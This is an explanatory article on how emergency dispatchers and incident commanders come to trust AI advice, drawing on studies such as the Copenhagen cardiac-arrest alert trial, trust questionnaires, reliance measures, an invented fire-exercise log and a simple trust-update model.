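# Trust Between Human and AI Decision-Makers in Emergency Response Teams

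## Emergency teams, AI advice and what trust means

Emergency response is the work that call-takers, dispatchers, fire, ambulance and police crews, and their commanders do from the first report of a danger until it ends. Emergency services have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI), meaning software that turns data into predictions, recommendations or decisions. It may transcribe a caller's words, forecast how high a river will rise or suggest which crew to send. The people who receive its output must decide how much weight to give it, often in seconds and with a life at stake. They risk repeating the AI's mistakes if they rely on it too much and losing its benefits if they rely on it too little. Researchers have studied this problem for decades as "trust in automation" among pilots, ships' crews and plant operators, and most of the vocabulary comes from that research.

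### A building fire, from call to command

Suppose a fire breaks out at night on the third floor of an apartment block. A resident dials the emergency number (911 in the United States, 112 in most of Europe). A call-taker types the address and the caller's account into the dispatch computer, sets a priority, and sends the nearest engines or passes the incident to a colleague who does. Christopher Ramos, a Californian police chief, writes in the trade article *Governing AI in emergency communications* that police dispatch has changed little since the 1980s, and the steps are much the same for a fire. At the building, an officer becomes incident commander, the person with authority over the response, and decides where crews go in, whom to bring out first and when to pull back.

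An AI could take part at any of these points. During the call, it could do the sensing by turning speech into text, translating it and flagging words such as "trapped". At dispatch, it could analyse the calls and work out that eleven of them, from three streets, concern one fire that needs four engines rather than two. While the crews are on the road, it could share information. A Police1 article, *Artificial intelligence, drones and robotics are redefining what's possible*, which presents a survey of first responders sponsored by the telecoms brand Verizon Frontline, describes an imagined scenario in which firefighters receive a building layout, hydrant locations and live drone footage on the way. At the scene, the AI could forecast when smoke will reach the second stairwell and advise the commander to clear it, or it could make the decision itself and send the evacuation message to residents'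 phones.

In a flood, the forecast comes first, perhaps days ahead, and the commander may have to order an evacuation before anyone has called for help.

### What services use in 2025 and 2026

Most of the AI now in use is at the start of this chain. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *How Is AI Being Integrated into Emergency Communications Centers (ECCs)?* (March 2025) lists examples. Nashville had been transcribing calls live since June 2024. Orleans Parish used live translation, and the agency reports that staff processed calls 70% faster because they no longer waited for an interpreter. In Hamilton County, Tennessee, software alerted a supervisor when certain keywords came up in a call. The list also includes wildfire sensors that notify call-takers and can send them thermal images.

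The largest reported effects of AI are on non-emergency lines, which the same staff usually answer. *AI-Driven Transformation in 9-1-1 Operations* (2025), a study by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, reports that AI cut non-emergency call volume by up to 40% at one Colorado centre and by 36% on average in Monterey County. The agency drew on a symposium, four site visits and 14 interviews. Its figures count calls that people no longer have to take and don't measure whether callers got the right answer. Norfolk, Virginia, added an AI non-emergency line in September 2026, while trained people still answer its 911 calls with a live AI transcript in view, according to WVTF's *Calling Norfolk police for something that's not an emergency?* (2026). In WTKR's *Norfolk uses artificial intelligence to handle thousands of non-emergency calls*, the city's 911 manager hopes the line will make emergency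 response faster but gives no data showing that it has.

How common AI is in emergency communications centres depends on what counts as use. Carey's *Survey* (2026), a trade-press report on answers from 740 emergency communications professionals, says 42% of American centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI. SecurityInfoWatch's *Survey Finds Two-Thirds of 911 Centers Are Using or Exploring AI* (2026), published the same day, seems to describe the same survey but to reach its higher figure by including centres that are "exploring" AI. The professional association APCO International ran the survey with RapidSOS, which sells AI tools to these centres. Respondents wanted AI to start with routine work: transcription, translation and non-emergency calls.

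Outside the call centre, forecasting is the most mature use. SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a review that European science academies wrote for the European Commission, found that AI does well at environmental monitoring, early warning and damage assessment from satellite images. It does badly in new situations, where training data are lacking, and in decisions that involve moral trade-offs. A system that predicts floods well in one river basin may fail in another where the hydrology and sensors differ. In workshops for a Virginia Tech case study, *To What Extent Should Emergency Managers Trust Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), American emergency managers described using AI to improve hazard forecasts and plan evacuation routes. Most remained cautious, partly because they could not see how the systems reached their results.

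AI systems that answer emergency calls, rank them and send crews on their own are still mostly being tested in trials. AI systems answer 911 calls directly only in rare circumstances, according to the Independent Tribune's *Emergency assistance*. The best-studied tool for advising dispatchers during live emergency calls is a cardiac-arrest alert tested in Copenhagen.

These tools differ in how much they do without a person, which engineers call the level of automation. At the lowest level, the AI only shows information, such as a live transcript. At higher levels, it recommends an action, prepares one and waits for approval, or goes ahead unless a person stops it within a set time. At the highest level, it acts alone. One control room can use several levels at once. Norfolk's staff read transcripts of emergency calls and make every decision themselves, while an AI on the city's non-emergency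 line tells callers where the storm shelters are without a staff member on the call.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. The agent may be a person or a machine. Trust in a smoke forecast matters when a commander cannot see a stairwell (uncertainty) and has a crew inside it (vulnerability). If the commander can see that the stairwell is clear, there is no need to trust the forecast. The US National Academies' 2022 research review, *Human-AI Teaming*, uses the same definition.

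Other researchers define trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or even as the act of doing so. Lee and See define it as an attitude to separate it from the intention and behaviour that follow. In their model, which they borrow from social psychology, beliefs about a machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Reliance is the behaviour, which here means following, checking, ignoring or overriding the AI's advice.

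Circumstances often prevent operators from using a system they trust. An operator may intend to use it but run out of time, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Circumstances can also lead staff to use a system they distrust. A call-taker with a Vietnamese speaker on the line and no interpreter will use machine translation whatever they think of it. A log of how often staff accepted the AI's advice is therefore poor evidence of how much they trust it, since workload and confidence in their own judgement also affect how often they accept it.

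Trustworthiness is a property of the AI, not of the person using it. It is what the system can do, how reliably, and under which conditions. It can change without anyone in the control room noticing. A vendor can improve it, and it can fall when a town changes its street layout or a new kind of incident appears.

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the AI can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the AI's capabilities, and undertrust is trust that falls short of them. Lee and See call the latter "distrust", but "undertrust" is safer because the National Academies cite evidence that active distrust is a separate attitude, not simply low trust.

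Trust also has to be calibrated to each task. In Craighead County, Arkansas, an AI system on the non-emergency line handled many questions about records and warrants, but early on it told some people reporting car crashes to file a report online, although the county always sends an officer to a crash. This account is second-hand, as *AI cut Arkansas dispatchers' call load by 56%* (Taylor) retells a local television report. Still, it shows why one overall level of trust in the AI is of little use, since a dispatcher there had reason to trust the system with records enquiries and to worry about how it handled crashes.

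### Both errors in one trial

The Copenhagen tool analysed emergency calls second by second and showed the dispatcher a prominent on-screen warning when it detected a possible cardiac arrest. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, ran a randomised trial from September 2018 to the end of 2019. Each time the model detected a possible arrest, the trial randomly determined whether the dispatcher saw the warning. Across all the calls it processed, the model identified 85.0% of cardiac arrests, while dispatchers identified 77.5%.

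The warnings made almost no difference. Among the confirmed cardiac arrests that the model had flagged, dispatchers who saw the warning recognised 296 of 318 (93.1%), and those who did not see it recognised 304 of 336 (90.5%). This difference could easily be due to chance. If the dispatchers who saw the warnings had acted on every one, they would have recognised the other 22 arrests too, and they would have recognised the 296 about 20 seconds sooner.

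This is probably undertrust in part, but the trial recorded what dispatchers did, not what they thought of the tool. A dispatcher who did not act on an alert may have doubted it or been busy calming the caller. The tool also gave no reasons for its alerts, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out, so a dispatcher in doubt had no reasoning to check.

Overtrust is well documented outside the emergency services. Lee and See describe how the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation failed and the crew did not step in. In Copenhagen, overtrust would have meant treating each warning as a confirmed arrest. Of the 2,581 warnings assigned to the group that saw them, 2,122 (82%) were false. Blomberg and colleagues calculate that if dispatchers had obeyed every alert in both groups, they would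 have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7% in such dispatches.

That comes to about 28 extra ambulance runs for each extra arrest recognised. A dispatcher who knows that four warnings in five are false is well calibrated, and could still be right to act on all of them if the city has ambulances to spare. On a night when it has none, the same dispatcher with the same trust might be right to hold back. The right decision depends on more than knowing what to expect from the AI, which is one reason to take seriously the National Academies' warning that calibrated trust alone does not guarantee good performance.

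### What sets emergencies apart

Emergency dispatchers have less time than office workers to check an AI's answer. In Copenhagen, the AI's warning of a cardiac arrest appeared on average 1.4 minutes into the call, and dispatchers recognised the arrest at about 1.7 minutes, so a check lasting more than about 20 seconds would have used up the time the tool saved. Such deadlines push people towards accepting advice whole or ignoring it, and the pressure is greatest when the dispatch centre is busiest. The director of the centre in Anoka County, Minnesota, told CBS News that four building fires and a grass fire in one day had overwhelmed its dispatchers (*Anoka County to start using AI dispatcher for non-emergency calls*).

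Each member of an emergency team has different, incomplete information. In a fire, the caller on the third floor knows about the corridor, the crew knows the stairwell, and an AI may have readings from the smoke detectors on every floor. The National Academies note that people may distrust an AI that performs well because it acts on information they can't see, which makes sound advice look wrong to them. A commander in the stairwell cannot easily tell whether advice looks wrong for this reason or because a detector is broken.

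An emergency team may have formed only an hour earlier, when crews from several services met at the scene, and the people who receive an AI's advice may have had no part in choosing it. In Lake County, Indiana, a single centre handles calls for 44 police, fire and ambulance agencies, according to CBS News (*Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls*). If that centre adopted an AI that recommends dispatches, responders in all 44 agencies would be acting on its output, some of them for the first time during a serious fire. Without experience of their own, a new team would rely largely on what colleagues say about the AI, and the National Academies regard reputation and gossip as real influences on trust.

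Serious events are also rare, so even an accurate model can produce mostly false alarms. Of the 169,049 calls that the Copenhagen model processed, only 1,110 (about 0.7%) were confirmed cardiac arrests of the kind it was meant to detect. The model caught 85.0% of these, or about 943. It wrongly flagged only 2.6% of the other calls, but there were nearly 168,000 of them, so this produced about 4,370 false alarms. A warning was therefore correct only about 18% of the time (943 out of roughly 5,310), which probably affected dispatchers' trust in the model. For even rarer events, such as a dam failure, a commander may have to use an AI's advice without ever having seen it tested.

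People learn how far to trust a colleague by finding out whether the colleague was right. In emergencies they find out late or not at all. Blomberg and colleagues established which warnings were correct by matching calls to a national registry, long after the dispatcher had moved on to other calls. Some advice can never be checked. If a commander clears the second stairwell because smoke is forecast to reach it, and the smoke never does, nobody can say whether the forecast was wrong or the crews put the fire out in time. SAPEA draws a similar line between weather forecasts, which anyone can compare with the weather, and judgements about human behaviour or vulnerability, which have no such objective check. Dispatchers can also misread the absence of a warning. The Copenhagen model was out of service for about a quarter of the calls during the trial, and a dispatcher who saw no warning could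 not tell whether the model had found nothing or was switched off.

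## Measuring trust and reliance

The Copenhagen trial recorded only behaviour, so nobody can say how much of the lost benefit came from distrust. To find out, a service has to ask people about their trust as well as record their reliance. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, found 30 measures in use. Some of these are bodily signals such as heart rate, sweating and brain activity. They consider these signals too unproven for routine use, except for eye tracking, since people tend to look less often at a system they trust.

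### Asking people

The most widely used questionnaire is the Trust in Automation Scale. Respondents rate twelve statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven are favourable, such as "I am confident in the system", and five are unfavourable, such as "I am wary of the system". Researchers reverse the unfavourable ratings, so that a 2 counts as a 6, and then average all twelve to get the score.

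McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, tested a 12-question trust scale on 270 Americans, who each read a short story about an AI that had worked well or badly. For a medical diagnosis app, average trust was 4.66 when the app had worked well and 2.66 when it had worked badly. Twelve questions are too many to ask repeatedly during a task, so the researchers also made a three-question version covering how confident the person is in the AI, how reliable it seems and how far they can trust it. The trust score is the average of the three answers. In a further test with a shopping assistant, the short version separated good from bad performance more sharply (5.22 against 2.66) than the full one (5.05 against 3.45). The participants only read about these systems and never used them.

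Any questionnaire interrupts the work or, if given afterwards, depends on memory. Kohn and colleagues also report that the twelve-item scale tends to produce favourable answers, and that many researchers write their own single question, which makes studies hard to compare. They describe a lighter method in which people periodically report only whether their trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same. A commander could do that during an exercise with a single button press.

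Measuring calibration requires a different kind of question, because a trust score of 5 out of 7 cannot be compared with an AI's accuracy of 80%. The simplest is "How likely is this advice to be right?", answered as a percentage. Kohn and colleagues caution against using such questions alone, since a belief about accuracy is only one part of trust. A team can ask for the percentage with each piece of advice and use the three short statements at the end of the exercise.

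### Recording what people do

Behaviour is easier to record without disturbing anyone because software can log many actions as they happen. The most practical measures are how often people accept advice, whether they check it first, how long they take to decide and how often they override it. Researchers usually interpret high acceptance, little checking and quick decisions as signs of trust.

Workload affects whether people check a system's recommendations as well as whether they accept them, and Kohn and colleagues note that people with too little to do may check more. People also rely more on themselves when the risk is high. Response times are especially hard to interpret. Accepting a recommendation quickly suggests trust, but people who trust automation too much may react slowly when something goes wrong, because they weren't ready to step in.

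Acceptance rates also count cases in which the advice changed nothing. If a dispatcher was about to send four engines and the AI then recommends four, the log shows agreement. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) therefore uses two measures. The agreement fraction is the share of all decisions that match the AI's advice. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the AI's answer.

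When the advice is a number, a person can also move part of the way towards it. The weight of advice measures how far:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose a commander expects a river to peak at 4.0 metres, the AI forecasts 5.0, and the commander settles on 4.6. The weight of advice is the change in the commander's estimate divided by the gap between the first estimate and the forecast, which is 0.6 ÷ 1.0, or 0.6. A value of 0 means the commander ignored the forecast, and 1 means the commander fully adopted it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes that the ratio becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the commander had started at 4.9 and moved to 5.2 because a colleague phoned in a gauge reading, the weight of advice would be 3, which would not measure the AI's influence. If the first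 estimate and the forecast are identical, the formula divides by zero.

Both the switch fraction and the weight of advice require a first answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI, 20 of which asked participants to decide once before seeing the advice and again afterwards. On a live emergency call, that extra step adds seconds of delay. A control room could instead save what the dispatcher has entered by the time the advice arrives. It could also hide the advice on randomly chosen calls, as Blomberg and colleagues did in Copenhagen. The calls without advice then show what dispatchers do unaided, though only on average.

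### Separating good reliance from bad

A high weight of advice is good if the AI is right and bad if it is wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes this distinction: such figures describe how much people rely on AI, while appropriate reliance means both using helpful advice and rejecting unhelpful advice. Researchers measure it with two rates, which look only at cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first and one of them was right:

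- **Switching to correct advice** (relative AI reliance): of the cases where the person's first answer was wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person changed to the right answer.
- **Keeping a correct answer** (relative self-reliance): of the cases where the person's first answer was right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person stuck to it.

A person who always follows the AI's advice scores 100% on switching and 0% on keeping, and a person who never follows it scores the reverse. Scoring high on both requires telling good advice from bad.

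Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, measured both rates in 223 dermatologists. Each dermatologist rated 24 skin lesion images from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), then saw an AI's answer and could revise their own. The researchers described the AI as 80% accurate and made it wrong on 5 of the 24 images.

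The dermatologists switched to the right answer in only 139 (10.0%) of the 1,384 cases where they were wrong at first and the AI was right. They kept the right answer in 487 (85.6%) of the 569 cases where they were right at first and the AI was wrong. Their average accuracy rose by one percentage point, to about 65%, but copying the AI every time would have given 79%. The scoring makes the dermatologists look slightly more stubborn than they were, because any mark from 41 to 60 counted as wrong. For example, a dermatologist who moved from 30 to 55 after correct advice of 80 had a weight of advice of 0.5 but still counted as not having switched.

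The AI's advice and the dermatologist's final answer were both right in 2,986 of the 5,352 cases, but in 2,847 of those the dermatologist had been right before seeing the advice. An acceptance rate would not distinguish these cases from those in which the dermatologist changed a wrong answer to the right one after seeing the advice.

Dermatologists who reported more trust in the AI switched to correct advice more often and kept their own correct answers less often. Both effects were small. Küper and colleagues state that trust explained 24.1% of the variance in switching and 21% in keeping, but these are evidently correlations of 0.24 and 0.21 printed as percentages. The paper's test statistics imply 5.9% and 4.4%, in line with the 5.8% reported for weight of advice. The paper also reports a Cohen's d of 4.5 for the gain in accuracy, which should be about 0.2.

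More trust therefore helped in disagreements where the AI was right and hurt in those where the dermatologist was right. The AI was right in 71% of these disagreements, so a general rise in trust would probably have made these dermatologists more accurate. It would have made them less accurate if the AI had been wrong in most of them.

Emergency dispatchers may well behave more like the dermatologists Küper and colleagues studied than like the participants in most reliance research. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 tested lay people or online workers. The dermatologists kept their own correct answers more often, and took correct advice less often, than lay people who had to date works of art in an earlier study. The Copenhagen dispatchers, also professionals, hardly changed their behaviour when they saw the warnings.

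Other research finds a similarly loose link between what people report and what they do. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both and found that the average correlation across people was "quite low". When experimenters made automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as use. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a stronger correlation of 0.43 between people's own statements about relying on an AI and how often they followed its advice, but this still leaves about 82% of the variation unexplained. By contrast, in the studies by McGrath and colleagues, models that included the trust score explained at least 70% of the variation in whether people said they would use the AI, so statements of intent are a poor substitute for a record of behaviour.

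The two rates also help in judging design changes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet people rejected wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations did not measurably help people tell right advice from wrong, and the overall figure alone would not have shown this.

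### First aid on ChatGPT's instructions

Grace, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Communication in First Aid Response*, measured both trust and performance in a simulated emergency. Between February and April 2024, 25 students and staff at an American university, none with formal first aid training, went one at a time into a cubicle where a mannequin was bleeding fake blood from a deep shoulder wound. ChatGPT spoke to them by phone, acting as a 9-1-1 call taker. The researchers had told it to give authoritative, lifesaving instructions, ask one question at a time and use fewer than 30 words per reply.

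Trained evaluators scored the first aid from 1 to 5, based on whether the participant found the right wound, covered it with cloth or gauze, pressed firmly and kept pressing until the end. Participants then rated their trust in ChatGPT on five statements, for a total between 5 and 25.

The five people who controlled the bleeding averaged 3.8 for first aid and 18.0 for trust, while the twenty who failed averaged 1.6 and 18.6. The best performer scored a perfect 5 for first aid but gave ChatGPT only 14 out of 25 for trust, and the one person who gave it the full 25 scored 1 for first aid. Across all 25 people, the correlation between first aid score and trust was about −0.17, which is indistinguishable from zero in a group this small. People who had longer conversations with ChatGPT tended to trust it less (a correlation of −0.52).

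ChatGPT's instructions varied between participants. It told 24 of the 25 to apply pressure but only 18 to maintain it. With 13, it mentioned repositioning the victim's body, which can cause harm in the wrong situation. One woman answered "no" when it asked whether the victim was conscious and breathing. ChatGPT went straight on to the bleeding, never mentioned resuscitation, and ended the call before help arrived. Her first aid score was 2, but she gave ChatGPT 18 for trust and said afterwards that it "gave good advice".

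People without training had little to compare the advice with, and many told interviewers that the instructions were clear and easy to follow. That probably explains why trust was about the same whether or not the first aid worked.

The experiment is too small to establish more than that. With only five successes, one unusual rating can shift the group's average, and trust among those five ranged from 14 to 24. The experiment had no comparison group with a human call-taker or with no help, so the results cannot show whether ChatGPT made the first aid better or worse. Some participants may also have known more about bleeding than others. The model is old, and a current one would probably give better instructions, but that alone would not enable an untrained caller to notice an occasional bad instruction.

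### A log of every piece of advice

If Grace and colleagues had collected only the trust ratings, which averaged 18.5 out of 25, the trial would have looked like a success. A team that tests an AI should therefore record five things for each piece of advice: how much the person trusted it, what the person did, whether the AI was right, when the advice arrived, and the final outcome. To calculate the two rates, the team also needs to record what the person planned to do before receiving the advice.

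The invented log below covers one incident commander's series of fire exercises. The organisers know how each fire will develop, so they know which advice is right. The trust column shows the commander's estimate of the chance that the advice was right. Arrival times count from the moment the commander had to commit to a plan.

| No. | AI's advice | Plan before advice | Trust | Arrival | What the commander did | AI right? | Outcome |
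|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear stairwell 2, smoke coming | Keep using it | 90% | 3 min before | Followed | Yes | Residents out safely |
| 2 | Use stairwell 1, no smoke expected | Avoid it | 80% | 2 min before | Followed | No | Crew met smoke, withdrew unhurt |
| 3 | Evacuate floor 4, smoke coming | Leave residents in place | 90% | 1 min after | Too late to follow | Yes | Rescue by ladder |
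| 4 | Reopen stairwell 2, no smoke expected | Keep it closed | 80% | 4 min before | Checked by radio, overrode | No | Nobody exposed |
| 5 | Call two more engines | Call none | 40% | 5 min before | Ignored | Yes | Fire reached the roof |
| 6 | Call one more engine | Call none | 60% | 3 min before | Followed | Yes | Engine delayed, flat lost |
| 7 | Call two more engines | Call none | 50% | 4 min before | Ignored | Yes | Crews overstretched |
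| 8 | Release one engine | Keep it | 50% | 2 min before | Overrode | No | Engine needed later |

Calibration is measured by the gap between the average in the trust column and the share of advice that was right. Across all eight cases, the commander expected the AI to be right 67.5% of the time, and it was right in five (62.5%). The 5-point gap looks like good calibration.

The commander trusted the smoke forecasts too much and the advice on engines too little. Average trust in the forecasts (lines 1 to 4) was 85%, but only 2 of 4 were right, an overtrust of 35 points. Average trust in the engine advice (lines 5 to 8) was 50%, but 3 of 4 were right, an undertrust of 25 points. The two errors nearly cancel out in the total. A general message to trust the AI more or less would make one of them worse, so this commander needs to be warned about the forecasts and shown the AI's record on engines.

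Both rates have to exclude line 3 because the commander had no chance to use that advice. In four of the other cases, the plan was wrong and the AI was right, and the commander switched in two of them (lines 1 and 6), or 50%. In three cases, the plan was right and the AI was wrong, and the commander kept to the plan in two of them (lines 4 and 8), or 67%. Counting line 3 as a refusal would lower the first rate to 40% and blame the commander for the AI's delay. Outcomes need a separate column because good advice can end badly (line 6) and bad advice can do little damage (line 2). Reading the log in time order also shows how trust changes from one event to the next.

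A log from real incidents is harder to complete. If nobody can establish whether the AI's advice was right, the entry should be "unknown", because a guess would distort the accuracy figure. Whoever judges the advice should not know what the commander did, or the outcome may bias the judgement. The log should also include events for which the AI gave no warning. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, distinguishes agreeing with an alert from agreeing with the absence of one: false alarms discourage people from acting on alerts, while missed events make them less willing to accept silence as a sign that all is well. For each event without a warning, the log should record whether the AI was running.

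Eight lines are enough to show the arithmetic but far too few to judge a commander or an AI. Among the dermatologists, only about one case in nine combined a correct first answer with wrong advice. At that frequency, a service would have to log roughly 940 pieces of advice to collect 100 such cases, and a rate estimated from those 100 could still be off by up to 10 percentage points either way.

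## How trust changes after accurate, wrong and late advice

A commander's trust in the AI rises or falls a little each time they find out whether its advice was right. A simple rule for the size of these changes is enough to work out where trust ends up after many incidents and how late advice affects it. Experiments support parts of the rule, but most were not done in emergency settings, and the best evidence on late advice comes from studies of drivers.

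### A simple update rule

T is a person's trust in the AI, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). It rises by a(1 − T) after a success and falls by bT after a failure.

A success closes a fixed share, a, of the gap between present trust and complete trust, while a failure removes a fixed share, b, of present trust. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so T also stays in that range. When trust is already high, a success raises it only slightly, but a failure can lower it a lot. The rule has the same form as the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a standard model of learning from the 1970s in which a belief moves part of the way towards each new outcome.

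If a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, a commander's trust of 0.5 rises to 0.55 after a success or falls to 0.40 after a failure.

Over many pieces of advice, trust settles at the level where the average rise equals the average fall. If p is the share of successes, that happens when

pa(1 − T) = (1 − p)bT

Moving every term with T to one side gives pa = T(pa + (1 − p)b), and so

T = pa ÷ (pa + (1 − p)b)

For an AI that is right 80% of the time, T = 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.04) = 0.67. At that level, a success adds 0.033 and a failure subtracts 0.133, so four successes offset one failure, which matches the AI's four-to-one ratio of successes to failures. Trust fluctuates around 0.67, rising in small steps and dropping sharply after each failure. Initial trust does not appear in the formula, although its effect can last for many incidents.

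Suppose a quarter of the AI's correct answers come too late to use, and the commander counts these as failures. The AI is still right 80% of the time, but only 60% of its answers count as successes, so T settles at 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.08) = 0.43.

The values 0.1 and 0.2 are illustrative and do not come from measurements of emergency teams. The table shows how much the result depends on them. Its last column gives the result when failures and successes count equally (a = b), which reduces the formula to T = p.

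| AI | Share of successes (p) | Settled trust, failures count double | Settled trust, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 80%, never late | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Right 80%, one correct answer in eight late | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Right 90%, one correct answer in four late | 0.675 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Right 80%, one correct answer in four late | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.60 |

Starting from the bottom row, a vendor could raise trust to 0.54 by halving the late answers, but only to 0.51 by halving the errors. Fixing errors raises trust less because a quarter of the corrected answers would still arrive late.

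A commander whose trust is 0.43 undertrusts the AI by 17 points. The AI's advice is correct 80% of the time, but some of it comes too late, so it helps only 60% of the time. Trust concerns whether the AI will help, so it should be compared with the 60%. Comparing it with the 80% would overstate the shortfall as 37 points. A service that asks its staff "How likely is this advice to be right?" should ask separately how likely it is to come in time.

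### Whether failures weigh more than successes

The doubled weight of failures is an assumption, which Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) tested fairly directly in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*. Their 75 participants looked at 150 pictures and then, in each of 40 rounds, had to say which of two pictures they had seen before. They gave an answer, saw an automated aid's recommendation, answered again and learned whether their final answer was correct. They then marked their trust in the aid on a sliding scale, which the researchers converted to a score from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group, but participants knew only that it was imperfect.

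A correct recommendation raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average, and a wrong one lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0. When T is above 0.5, the rule produces bigger falls than rises even with equal weights, because there is more trust to lose than to gain. At a trust of 70, roughly where these participants ended up on average, equal weights would make each fall 2.3 times as large as each rise. In the two comparisons where only the aid's correctness differed, the falls were 2.6 and 3.1 times as large. On this rough calculation, the weight on failures (b) is only about 10 to 30% larger than the weight on successes (a).

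The final trust levels point to a bigger difference. After 40 rounds, trust averaged 56.6 in the 70% group, 73.8 in the 80% group and 81.6 in the 90% group. If a and b were equal, trust would approach 70, 80 and 90. If b were twice a, it would approach 54, 67 and 82. Matching the averages exactly would require b to be between 1.4 and 2 times a, depending on the group. But the scale ran from "I don't trust it at all" to "I trust it completely", so a person who marks 57 isn't necessarily estimating that the aid is right 57% of the time. People may also avoid the top of the scale.

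So failures probably do weigh more than successes in this task, by a factor between 1.1 and 2. The illustrative values of a and b are also too large for this task. At a trust of 70, they would give a rise of 3 points and a fall of 14. Values of a = 0.05 and b = 0.06 come closer to the changes in trust that Yang and colleagues measured.

How much trust rose or fell also depended on whether the advice changed the participant's answer. Correct advice raised trust by 1.9 points when it led the participant to switch from a wrong answer, but by 1.2 when the participant was already right. Wrong advice lowered trust by 5.0 points when it led the participant to abandon a correct answer, and by 3.7 when the participant kept it. An AI that mostly confirms what a dispatcher already knows will therefore gain trust slowly, and it will lose the most trust when the dispatcher follows its wrong advice.

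In some conditions, successes affect trust more than failures do. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, asked 200 people to judge, 50 times each, whether an AI was right from the confidence it displayed. The AI was right half the time in every group, but its stated confidence was too high in one group, too low in another, about right in a third and reversed in a fourth. The researchers then fitted a learning rule of the same family to the answers. With the overconfident AI, people learned more from its errors (a rate of 0.46) than from its correct answers (0.29). With the underconfident AI, they learned more from correct answers, and in the other two groups the rates were about equal. These rates apply to a different scale from T, so they cannot be used directly in the formula, but they suggest that people learn most from whatever contradicts the confidence on the screen. If so,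 a wrong smoke forecast shown with 95% certainty will reduce trust more than a wrong one shown with 60%.

A single glaring mistake by an AI may do less lasting damage to trust than a service would infer from its own log. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) examined what people did after an AI had contradicted something they were already sure of. On the next task, they changed their estimate in 10.7% of cases, against 22.0% at other times. This gap of 11.3 percentage points shrank to 0.7, which could be chance, once the analysis compared participants with their own usual behaviour and allowed for the round and the kind of recommendation. People who are often sure of themselves probably ignore advice more in any case, which would explain most of the raw gap.

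### Learning without feedback

Participants in Yang and colleagues' study learned after every round whether they had been right. Emergency teams often don't, and this difference may matter more than the exact ratio of a to b.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant. The researchers told the assistant to argue always for the right answer, always for the wrong one, or for each half the time. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21%. When they saw no correct answers, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded them slightly more often than the one that was always right, 48% of the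 time compared with 38%.

In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, which had 123 students and full feedback, students who disagreed with an assistant that was always right sided with it 80% of the time in the first conversation and 95% in the fourth. For an assistant that was always wrong, the rate fell from 56% to 35%. Reliance on the good assistant closed three-quarters of its distance to 100%, while reliance on the bad one lost only three-eighths of its starting value. Under the update rule, this would mean that successes count for more than failures, contrary to the assumption. But these percentages measure reliance, not trust, and each comes from only about 20 students. Across all four experiments, they conclude that reliance tended to start high and fall with evidence of errors, rather than build up from a low start.

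The update rule counts advice that nobody can check as neither a success nor a failure, so T does not change. p is therefore the share of successes among the cases people hear about. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and a crew hears of every failure, because failures lead to debriefings, but of only half the successes. The crew then sees two successes for each failure, so p is 0.67 instead of 0.80, and trust settles at 0.50 instead of 0.67, although the AI has not changed. A service can correct this with little effort by reporting successes to crews as regularly as failures.

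### Late alarms in a driving simulator

A forward collision warning sounds an alarm when a car is about to hit the vehicle in front. Like dispatchers, drivers who use it have seconds to act and may well act before the system does.

*The effect of alarm timing on driver behaviour* (Abe and Richardson, 2004) compared early, middle and late alarms in a simulator experiment. Drivers responded soonest with early alarms and trusted late ones the least. Trust was also lower when the alarm sounded after drivers had started to brake.

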